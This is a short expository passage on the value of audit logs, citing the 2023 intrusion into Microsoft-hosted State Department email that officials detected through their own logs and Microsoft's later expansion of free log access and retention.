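Programs can do most of the reading. Every day, they compare bookings with all the audit records, and a person only has to look at the differences. Beyond that, the records are valuable for rare events that nobody can predict. In 2023, a hacking group that Cybersecurity Dive describes as state-linked broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft and stole more than 60,000 emails from the US State Department. US officials discovered the intrusion by reviewing their own logs and told Microsoft. The logs they used were then available only to customers who paid for a premium service, so many other organisations could not have found the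 intruders this way. After heavy criticism, Microsoft made more of its logs available at no extra charge and, as Help Net Security reports, extended the default retention from 90 to 180 days.
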